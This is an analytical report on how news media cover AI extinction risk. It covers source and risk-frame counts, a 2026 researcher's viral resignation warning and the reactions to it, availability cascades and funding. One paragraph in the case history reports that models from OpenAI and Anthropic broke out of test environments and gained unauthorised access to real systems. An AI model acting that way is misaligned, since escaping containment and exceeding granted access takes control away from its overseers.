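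The choice of outlets also affects the counts. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 325 American news sources from 2012 to 2020 for four common ways of describing AI, such as a race between rivals or an economic gold rush. These descriptions appeared most often in PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, so a count that includes it as news partly measures what companies write about themselves.

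Researchers also have to decide whether to count people, quotations or articles. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten articles on AI in a month. It quotes the chief executive of an AI company once in each of eight articles, and in one of those eight it also quotes one of the company's engineers four times. It quotes six professors once each, across three articles, and two campaigners once each, in a single article.

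| Invented example: what one counts | Company staff | Professors | Campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (10) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Quotations (20) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Articles that quote at least one (10) | 80% | 30% | 10% |

The last row adds up to more than 100 percent because an article can quote several kinds of people. The newspaper quotes the company in 80 percent of its articles, but only 20 percent of the people it quotes work there. A critic of the coverage and the newspaper's editor could therefore each cite an accurate figure to support their view.

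Two coders also need to sort the same article the same way. Researchers usually check this by having both code a sample and comparing the results, but the raw rate of agreement can be misleading. If one article in ten is about extinction, two coders who assigned labels at random in that proportion would still agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Many researchers therefore report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A high alpha shows that the coders applied the categories consistently, but not that the categories were sensible.

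Recent studies often use a language model to sort thousands of articles, then check its answers against a smaller sample sorted by people. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of the cases it finds that are true. Researchers often combine the two into a score called F1, twice their product divided by their sum.

### Who gets quoted

J. Scott Brennen led a study of British news coverage in 2018 at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford. The institute's director, Nielsen, wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60 percent of the articles on AI centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry also supplied 33 percent of the unique sources, almost twice the share from academia.

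These two figures measure different things. A reporter can write about a product launch and quote three professors, so companies may decide what the news is even when they supply a minority of the sources. Like the first row of the invented table, the 33 percent counts each person only once, even an executive who appeared in fifty articles, so industry's share of all quotations could have been much higher.

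Companies were already leading the coverage in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, when few chief executives talked about extinction. This supports the suggestion by Swoboda and colleagues that executives owe their prominence to money and position. Nielsen also describes research in Canada, where newspapers treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted very few critics.

The figure for the New York Times is higher. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of its articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of the people mentioned, 61 percent worked in that industry and only 3.5 percent came from civil society organisations. Barakat noticed that the newspaper called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an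 "outside expert", which is a small example of what Bender meant by the construction of expertise.

The two studies don't show that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024, because they covered different countries and may have counted different units. Barakat reported neither the number of articles nor how well the coders agreed. Some of the articles were also bound to feature the industry, such as one about a judge dismissing a lawsuit by X, Elon Musk's social network, against a group that studies hate speech. The finding is still striking for a newspaper with plenty of access to academics, but it covers only that newspaper over three months.

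More recent figures come from CARMA, a commercial media-monitoring firm. Its report *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) covered 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that chief executives made up 43 percent of the leading groups of commentators. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis 2026), the firm's report on the first half of 2026, covered 6,006 articles from 45 countries and territories. Its chart shows that 30 percent of commentators were chief executives, 25 percent other senior executives, 22 percent regulators and 14 percent academics. Its summary gives the chief executives' share as "almost half", so it is unclear whether that share fell after 2025. On either figure, executives of all kinds supplied more than half of the commentary.

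A few people receive much of this attention. In Sanchis's ranking of AI company leaders, Musk had 30 percent of the coverage, Sam Altman 28 percent and Dario Amodei 17 percent. Amodei's share was 4 percent in 2025, and Sanchis attributes the rise to Anthropic's disputes with the American government. Coverage of academics is also concentrated. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier study of thirty years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70 percent of the space given to such experts. The paper also cites a sample of 3,098 articles from four outlets, in which the reporter Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of the articles.

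The critics are right that a small group of people does much of the talking, but most of them are executives. A ranking of company leaders could not include Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who run no AI company, so finding out how often reporters quote them would require a count by name.

### Boosters, alarmists and people who are both

Counting sources by employer does not show what they told the reporter. Musk, Altman and Amodei have all signed public warnings about AI, but they also sell it and regularly promise great things from it. A coder who records only employers would put Altman's prediction of abundance in the same category as his warning of catastrophe, along with statements from worried employees such as Evan Hubinger.

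Other evidence suggests that executives mostly appear in the news promoting AI. Sanchis found that articles featuring chief executives were considerably more positive about AI than those featuring any other group, and mostly concerned productivity, innovation and growth. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that articles were also more positive when only an AI tool's developers or vendors discussed it. If company leaders mostly talked to reporters about extinction, we would expect less positive articles. But coverage that is positive on average could still include a few very alarming interviews, and people may remember those best.

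Readers may also distrust the people they hear from most. CARMA surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries alongside its count for 2026. Sanchis reports that respondents trusted academics most as a source on AI and chief executives among the least. Executives could still set the agenda, even for readers who distrust them. Lists of sources also omit who paid for the reporting, which is sometimes a foundation with its own views on AI risk.

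### Who writes the opinion pages

Opinion pages give outsiders more room, since professors and campaigners can write there at length without waiting for a reporter to contact them. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied who wrote such pieces in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. They found 318 debate and opinion articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were actually about it. Academics wrote 31 of those, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and people from companies co-wrote the other four.

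Bruinsma and colleagues concluded that an academic elite, rather than politicians, was leading the debate. That is unusual in Sweden, where parties have traditionally shaped public opinion on technical subjects, including computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s. The conclusion fits their numbers, but authorship is an imperfect measure of leadership because ministers can influence a debate through speeches or bills without writing for a newspaper, and editors decide whose articles appear.

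Only 11 of this elite's articles were about long-term risks, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. The coders classed another 31 as about short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, and 32 as not about risk. They put an article in a risk category only if risk was part of its core argument. No politician, non-governmental organisation or computer scientist wrote any of the 11 articles on long-term risks, although computer scientists were the largest group of academic authors. One mathematician wrote four of the 11.

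The 15 articles with computer scientists among their authors are too few to represent the profession, and computer scientists who choose to write opinion articles may be untypical. The articles are therefore weak evidence for a conclusion critics could draw, that a few persistent authors keep the subject of extinction alive without much support from people who build computer systems. The coding also involved judgment, and Bruinsma and colleagues could not measure agreement between their three coders because they divided the articles among them. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, including one whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, so a colleague coded both.

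### Which risks the news reports

Ryazanov and colleagues tested whether coverage became more alarming after ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular free news sites, all published within six months of that date, and used software to label 49,120 sentences with "semantic frames". A semantic frame is a type of situation with set roles. A warning, for example, involves someone who warns and something they warn about. These frames are narrower than the ones media scholars usually study.

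The share of articles containing at least one frame related to danger rose fairly modestly, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, but the number of articles rose from 132 to 842 a month. Multiplying the two gives an estimated increase from about 50 to about 377 articles a month with some language of danger on these sites. People who noticed a sudden surge in coverage of AI danger in early 2023 were right, even though most articles still contained no such language.

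Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT's release (35 and 31 percent) and about two thirds of those from after it (64 and 67.5 percent). Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change partly to specific abuses such as AI-assisted fraud. The other main cause was that broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 percent of the sentences. Some of these threats presumably referred to extinction, but a mention of "the dangers of AI" could equally refer to unemployment.

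The sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it includes the response to the pause letter but almost none of the response to the statement. It also excludes paywalled newspapers such as the New York Times and the Washington Post.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a later and much larger study, has a separate category for extinction. The researchers collected 42,853 articles on AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list every negative effect that each article reported. The model found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 of the articles.

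Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent of those 16,312 articles. Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 32.9 percent, and cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI, in 14.2 percent. Risks from unsafe content, such as sexual images of children, appeared in 8.3 percent. Existential risks were the second least common category at 7.2 percent, ahead of environmental risks at 1.9 percent. An article could count towards several categories.

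Discrimination and bias, which are part of the legal category, appeared in 13 percent of the articles, nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risks. This is evidence against the claim that newspapers neglect bias in favor of extinction. People who think environmental damage is the bigger problem have more reason to complain, because newspapers reported existential risks almost four times as often as environmental ones.

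These figures depend on how accurately GPT-4o sorted the negative effects. Two of the researchers agreed almost perfectly when they sorted 1,060 of them by hand (an alpha of 0.97), but GPT-4o matched them much less closely, with an average F1 of 0.60. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six of their twelve categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70 percent of the cases. Even if it missed 30 percent of the mentions of existential risk and wrongly added none, the true figure would be only about 10 percent.

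### Categories, countries and politics

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a smaller study by the same three researchers, compared six countries over the same period but instead sorted the harms into seven categories from a catalogue compiled at MIT. It has no separate category for extinction. The nearest is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which includes both an AI that escapes human control and a chatbot that gives unreliable answers. This category appeared in 20 percent of the American articles that reported some harm. Quoting that figure for existential risk alone would greatly exaggerate its share.

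Within this category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about weak safeguards and unreliable systems, while right-leaning ones wrote about loss of control and extinction. The 27-country study found a similar but small difference, with existential risks appearing in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning American outlets also covered misuse of AI more often than others did, but this coverage included fears that the government would make AI "woke". These results do not fit well with the view that liberal newspapers are preoccupied with extinction.

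Allaham and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between countries in every category except privacy and security. Economic and environmental harms, for example, appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles but 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Averages can therefore hide these differences, and so can samples of English-language news, which are probably a poor guide to what most people in India or Israel read.

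Piper and Pearman studied the morals of AI news stories rather than the risks they reported. They used language models to extract a moral from each article, and compared outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East up to September 2024. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. But North American news was also more negative in general. About 33 percent of its articles on AI were negative, compared with 41 percent of its articles on other subjects. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in caution shrank to 5 points.

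That adjustment may go too far, since a story can be negative because it describes a danger from AI. The raw comparison is better evidence. If newspapers were panicking about AI in particular, their articles about it should have been more negative than the rest of the news, but in North America they were less negative.

### Does extinction get most of the attention?

None of these studies supports the claim if "attention" means the number of articles. The table shows the category closest to existential risk in each count. Most of these categories cover more than extinction, so they tend to overstate its share.

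| Count | Closest category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Imbrie and colleagues, American news, 2012–2020 | "Killer robots", including any mention of existential risk | 0.4% of articles mentioning AI |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, Swedish opinion pages to October 2023 | Long-term risk as a core argument | 15% of articles about AI, or 26% of those about risk |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries, 2022–2024 | Existential risks | 7% of articles reporting harm, or about 3% of all articles on AI |
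| Allaham and colleagues, American news, 2022–2024 | Safety, failures and limitations of AI systems | 20% of articles reporting harm |

The first row is the least reliable, because Imbrie and colleagues searched for set phrases and would have missed warnings worded differently. Over 95 percent of the articles they searched used none of their four descriptions, and many were plain financial reporting. Even so, only a very large error could put the true share above half in any row.

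Weiss-Blatt and colleagues collected striking examples rather than counts. These include a June 2023 *Time* cover that read "The End of Humanity", a British tabloid headline about evil robots, and opinion articles by Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark. Because they chose the examples to illustrate extreme rhetoric, the examples show that it reached prestigious outlets but not how common it was there.

Their claim is easier to defend if "attention" means what readers notice. A content analysis usually gives a magazine cover the same weight as a paragraph on page 20, although far more people see the cover. In February 2023 Kevin Roose of the New York Times described a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot tried to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer later called it one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history, but a content analysis would count it as one article.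 If articles about extinction attract many more readers than articles about privacy, they could get a large share of attention from a small share of coverage. Newspapers have the readership figures that would settle this.

Extinction may also have dominated for short periods. Allaham and colleagues found roughly 1,180 articles mentioning existential risk over 34 months, when newspapers published about 480 articles a month reporting some harm from AI. If half of the 1,180 had appeared in May and June 2023, extinction would have featured in the equivalent of about 60 percent of an average month's articles on harm in each of those months, and the overall share would still be 7 percent. This split is hypothetical, and coverage in 2023 was probably heavier than average, which would lower the 60 percent. A monthly count would show how high the peak was.

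Counts of articles that mention extinction may miss some that are motivated by fear of it. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined an analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts with 57 interviews, and identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the main disputes about AI. A columnist could argue for a pause because of fears about superintelligence but write only about "safety", and a coder looking for mentions of extinction would miss that column.

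### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

The detailed counts of risk stop in 2024, before *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared, but CARMA's broader figures continue to June 2026. Sanchis reports that the positive share of AI coverage fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in the first half of 2026. Risks rose from 28 to 33 percent of all mentions of an opportunity or a risk, though opportunities were still mentioned about twice as often.

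In 2025 the leading risk was AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight. This is the result most favourable to Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, since losing control of AI is central to the argument about extinction. But the category could also include a bank that lets software refuse loans without a person checking. By the first half of 2026, cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons had overtaken it. Sanchis tracked sixteen storylines, and "AI as an existential threat" was not among the top four, which were AI as a boost to productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race between countries. Bias made up only 3 percent of the objections to AI that the firm counted.

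All these counts predate the surge of warnings in autumn 2026, which included Jacob Coxon's. The share of coverage that mentions extinction could easily have been much higher then than in any of the samples, and reporters may also have quoted different people. A new count of names and topics would help to establish this, but it would not test Ball's complaint that journalists hardly asked where the warnings came from. To test that, coders would also have to record what interviewers asked after a warning.

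## Case histories: why some warnings spread and others did not

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His first post had more than 100 million views by the next day. Far more eminent people had given similar warnings since 2023 and drawn much less attention.

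In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared Coxon's thread with four earlier episodes and judged that none had prompted such an immediate political response from both American parties.

| Warning | Who gave it | Claim | Reach | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit from Google, May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning | General AI may be much closer than he had thought, and could end in catastrophe | New York Times interview; no count of views | None as immediate, though he signed the statement on extinction later that month |
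| Exit from OpenAI, May 2024 | Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling superhuman AI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views | None comparable |
| Exit from Anthropic, February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, of its safeguards team | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views | None comparable |
| Open letter, July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist | The US government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | No count | None comparable |
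| Exit from Anthropic, September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, a researcher with about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic | Both companies are racing to superintelligence and gambling with people's lives | 169 million views in five days | Two US senators and two British politicians spoke out within about two days |

X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for several views. An Associated Press story published by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), wrongly reported 100 million views as 100 million people. But the gap between Coxon's post and Leike's is too large for repeat views to explain.

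The warnings also differed more than Lichtenberg acknowledged. He called Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Coxon told readers that they might die, whereas the sentence Lichtenberg quoted from Leike is a complaint about one company's priorities, which a reader could take as office politics.

### The thread and the reply

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In seven posts he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private. He thought Anthropic understood the danger but felt it had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He suggested the solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with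 our lives*, pointed out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later, judging by the timestamps on the posts reproduced by Marcus and by Geudens (2026) in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His reply had 37.2 million views when Marcus reproduced it, about six times as many as Leike's resignation.

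Other insiders joined in. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the moment called for extreme caution. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without better alignment, he expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence. According to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* in Axios, many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

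Part of the shock came from how differently people interpreted the number. Axios explained that inside an AI company, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outsiders compared it with the far smaller risks they accept from aircraft or medicines. The outsiders' reading seems fair, because being very uncertain whether a product will kill everyone is no reason to feel safer about it.

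### Interviews, senators and Amodei

Coxon was more careful in interviews the next day than in his thread. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought that staff sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pressing on. His account of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with his first post, which said that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he considers the race itself irresponsible.

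Two summaries of his CNN interview with Anderson Cooper would have left readers with very different impressions. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reported that people did not need to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. According to Marcus, Coxon told Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Both can be accurate, because a danger that is absent today can arrive by 2031.

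Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators the following week. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Some of this would have happened anyway. paddo (2026) pointed out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI. Cruz's remark is better evidence that the thread changed what a politician was willing to say, but it didn't commit him to anything.

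Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 12 September with an essay calling for slower development. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* led with his plea to "make wise use of the time we gain". The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In paddo's view, Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but proposed the opposite remedy, because the essay said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

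Slowing down is at least a step towards stopping, so "opposite" is too strong. But Amodei's plan left Anthropic to decide its own pace, with outside evaluators invited to watch, and Coxon had specifically objected to private companies making such decisions.

### What is known about Coxon's motives

Coxon's critics first attacked his experience. Some said he had spent only six weeks at Anthropic, and one called him an entry-level employee. He had been there for four months, after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus thinks fears of extinction are absurd, but he defended Coxon. He suggested that the false claims about Coxon's time at Anthropic might have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. He also found no real evidence for the claim, made in a thread, that Coxon was a Democratic operative.

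Money is unlikely to have been Coxon's motive. He told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he stood to lose money if governments took his advice and stopped AI companies from improving their models.

The evidence that Coxon had help with publicity is stronger. Eighteen minutes before his thread appeared, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting him, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo saw this as an ordinary press embargo, in which a source gives a reporter a story in advance on condition that it appears at an agreed time.

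On 24 September the online publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety figures as clients, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any third party. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the publication's summary, which relies on unnamed sources, in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Smith (2026) repeated the story for the conservative site RedState in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*.

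If the report is correct, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, which is a reason to check his other claims about himself. That deception wouldn't undermine his description of what AI researchers believe, because Hubinger and others confirmed it under their own names. Television bookings can't explain the first 100 million views, because the Associated Press reported that figure on the afternoon of 9 September and Cooper's programme airs in the evening. But a publicist could have arranged the newspaper exclusive and told the people behind friendly accounts when to expect the thread.

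Ben Goertzel, who has worked on general-purpose AI for decades, made a different accusation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that Coxon belonged to an organised movement of people who fear AI before he joined either company, and that he chose his moment to speak. But Goertzel thought the fear itself was "heartfelt". If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon's alarm is weaker evidence about AI than it first appeared, because he may have kept the opinion he arrived with rather than become alarmed by what he saw at the companies.

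### Did the messenger make the difference?

Hinton and Leike were both far more eminent than Coxon, so seniority can't explain his reach. He seems to have first revealed his personal sacrifice in his interview with Mills, when the post already had about 115 million views, so although it might have made him more believable, it probably doesn't explain those views.

Hubinger's reply is a more promising explanation. According to Axios, the warning became "vastly more explosive" when he endorsed it. paddo argued that the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations, while this time their own senior staff agreed in public. The order of events fits, since Hubinger replied within an hour and a half.

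Even if each of the 37.2 million views of Hubinger's reply had led to a view of Coxon's first post, that would account for less than a third of the post's total at the time. News stories about the reply must have sent others to the thread, though nobody has published a count. X could help settle how much the reply mattered by releasing hourly view counts. If the thread was already spreading just as fast before the reply, Hubinger's endorsement mattered less than Axios and paddo believe.

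paddo also borrowed the term "preference cascade" from Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wants staff at AI companies to quit. In a preference cascade, people who have privately held an opinion for a long time say so once they see that others share it. That describes some of the staff who spoke up. It exaggerates how secret the opinion was, though, because Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20 percent.

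The July letter also fits poorly with the theory that insiders' support explains why some warnings spread. More than 1,100 people inside the companies signed it, including some senior to Hubinger. But its request for tools for "deliberately pacing" development was much harder to turn into a headline than a prediction that everyone might die. Perhaps insiders' support matters mainly when the claim they support is blunt.

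### A public already hostile to data centres

Lichtenberg thought the public had become more willing to listen. When Hinton resigned in May 2023, ChatGPT was about five months old and data centres were not yet a political issue. Three organisations that track public opinion in the United States found that it turned against data centres in February and March 2026.

By September, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64 percent of respondents did not think building data centers rapidly was good, and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71 percent opposed having one in their own area. In the first three months of the year, local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had welcomed the industry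 and then moved to restrict it.

People who already resent AI companies over their electricity bills may well be quicker to share a post that accuses those companies of recklessness. This would help explain why politicians responded so fast, since voters were already complaining to them about AI. Resentment over bills is a less obvious reason to believe that AI could cause human extinction, and many of the people who saw the thread were presumably outside America. Funding records can help show how far paid campaigns amplified the backlash.

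Public hostility alone was not enough to make a warning spread. The July letter spread less than Coxon's warning, although it appeared only about two months earlier, when public opinion was almost the same. Sharma's post is weaker evidence, because it appeared just as opinion was turning.

The public also had a more direct reason to worry. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations. People who had seen those reports might have found Coxon's warning more believable than Leike's two years earlier, whatever they thought of data centres. The escapes and the backlash happened in the same year, so the timing of Coxon's success does not show how much each contributed.

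### How an availability cascade works

An availability cascade is a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people repeat it, whether or not it is true. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the process in 1999 to explain why some risks suddenly alarm a whole country while others, just as serious, do not. It works roughly as follows:

1. Someone describes a danger vividly, and other people repeat the description.
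2. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, so the repetition makes the danger seem more likely.
3. Some of them say publicly that they are worried, and others who know little about the subject treat this as evidence.
4. Still others go along because they don't want to seem ignorant or callous.
5. All these statements are further repetitions, so the danger comes to mind still more easily and the process continues from step 2.

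Step 3 can mislead even people who reason carefully. Suppose everyone starts with no idea whether a danger is serious, and each person has a private hunch that is right 70 percent of the time. They speak one after another. Ana and Ben both have hunches that the danger is serious, and say so. Carla's hunch is that it isn't, but two hunches outweigh one, so she sensibly says it is serious. Dev realises that Carla would have said this whatever her hunch was, so her statement tells Dev nothing new about the danger. Dev is therefore in the same position as Carla, and so is everyone who speaks afterwards.

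A thousand people may agree because of only two hunches. The group settles on whichever answer first gets two ahead of the other. If the hunches are independent and anyone who faces a tie goes with their own, the group will settle on the right answer about 84 percent of the time. If all thousand people wrote down their hunches before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost never be wrong.

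A cascade can form whether or not the danger is real. Carla and Dev would have followed the two hunches whether they were correct or mistaken. Calling the reaction to Coxon a cascade therefore does not refute him, and 169 million views do not make his claim more credible than Sharma's. Lichtenberg makes this point too, but he also treats the crowd's reaction as "the wisdom of crowds". Crowds are wise when their members judge independently, and in a cascade they stop doing so.

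Some of the evidence does fit a cascade. A few accounts shared the thread in its first minutes, X showed the rising view count to everyone who saw the thread, and each news story gave other outlets a reason to run their own. Kuran and Sunstein also wrote about activists who deliberately start cascades, which is more or less what Goertzel accuses Coxon's supporters of doing.

Hubinger, Benton and Pachocki, unlike Carla, knew directly what people at their companies believed, so their support was evidence for that part of Coxon's claim. It was weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, because many people in AI safety learned the argument from the same few books and forums.

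A cascade also requires people to change what they believe, or at least what they say, which view counts don't measure. Coxon's first post had about 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts when paddo counted 169 million views, or about one repost per thousand views. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts and 1 million views, or one repost per two hundred views, so it was reposted about five times as often per view. This is probably because a post's first readers are its most sympathetic ones and Coxon's spread far beyond them, but it suggests that many people saw his thread without being moved by it. Polls on AI risk are better evidence of whether anyone changed their mind.

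### Five warnings, chosen because they were famous

The explanations are compatible. An angry public could have made a cascade easier to start, and the endorsement in Hubinger's reply could have started it. Five cases are too few to show how much each contributed. Coxon's thread differed from the July letter in its author, its wording, its mention of human deaths and its newspaper exclusive, and any one of these might be enough to explain the difference in how far they spread. Chance could also matter a great deal, because a post can reach many times more people if a few users with large followings happen to notice it in its first hour.

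Lichtenberg's choice of cases makes this worse. He wrote about "notable" exits and statements, and few journalists would call a resignation notable if hardly anyone had read about it. Suppose thirty other researchers had resigned with equally blunt warnings, colleagues had endorsed ten of them, and hardly anyone had noticed any of the thirty. Blunt wording and colleagues' support would then look like poor explanations of Coxon's success, but comparing the five famous warnings would not reveal this. A fairer study would list every public resignation over safety since 2023, record who backed it and how it was worded, and only then look up how many people saw it.

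### One sentence on its way into policy

Public attention is only one route to influence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on its website ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fifteen weeks later, on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament in one of the most important speeches in European politics.

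The statement spread in large part because of who signed it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that the signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists. The statement also gave no probability, date or remedy, which left out nearly everything they might have disagreed about. Hinton himself has at different times put the risk at 10 percent within twenty years and at more than 50 percent, and he could have signed it holding either view. Because it proposed no remedy, executives could sign it without promising to stop AI development, and politicians could quote it without promising a law. Coxon's thread had a deadline and suggested a ban, which probably made it more exciting to read but harder for an official to adopt.

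Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They cite von der Leyen's speech as evidence that the idea is "materializing in policy decisions". The speech shows that she took words from the statement. The rest of their evidence is more mixed. In October 2024 the Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it might have wanted such a prominent scientist even if he had not signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which was a much more direct attempt to turn the idea into law.

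Bareis and colleagues also argue that Vice President JD Vance's close ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is unconvincing, at least for Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster. Close ties do not show that either investor persuaded Vance of anything, let alone of an idea that Andreessen opposes.

### Newcomers and established names

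Coxon's success counts against the claim that a few established authors control the debate, if control means deciding who gets heard. He was a little-known researcher who had written no popular book and led no organisation, yet he drew more attention in a day than Leike's and Sharma's resignations combined. He also drew more attention than the July letter, which had famous names on it.

Established figures seem to have more influence over what newcomers say. Coxon had not explained in detail how AI would kill everyone, and Marcus presumed he was relying on something like Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Established names also helped the 2023 statement reach von der Leyen. Established figures can benefit when a newcomer goes viral, because producers then need someone to explain the danger at greater length. According to one of Pirate Wires' sources, DEY. had prepared for this by booking Soares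 for interviews to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

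## Funding and lobbying records: who pays to shape the debate

Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of buying attention, whether through publicists, video sponsorships or lobbyists. Critics of the safety movement point to a few billionaires who fund hundreds of institutes and campaigns, while its supporters point to investors and AI companies that pay for election advertising and favorable posts. There is plenty of evidence for both accusations. But the records cover very different kinds of spending, so adding up the wrong items can make either side look much richer than the other.

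### What the $2.9 billion counts

In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had already argued that panic about AI leads to harmful regulation, put the funding of groups concerned with existential risk at $2.879 billion. About $2.034 billion of this, or 71 percent, came from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Weiss-Blatt left out another $868 million, which would have raised the total to about $3.75 billion.

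The total mixes past grants, transfers and projected commitments, which are hard to add together. If a donor transfers $10 million to a fund and the fund grants the same $10 million to a research group, counting both steps gives $20 million. A projected commitment is money that a funder expects to promise, so nobody has spent it yet.

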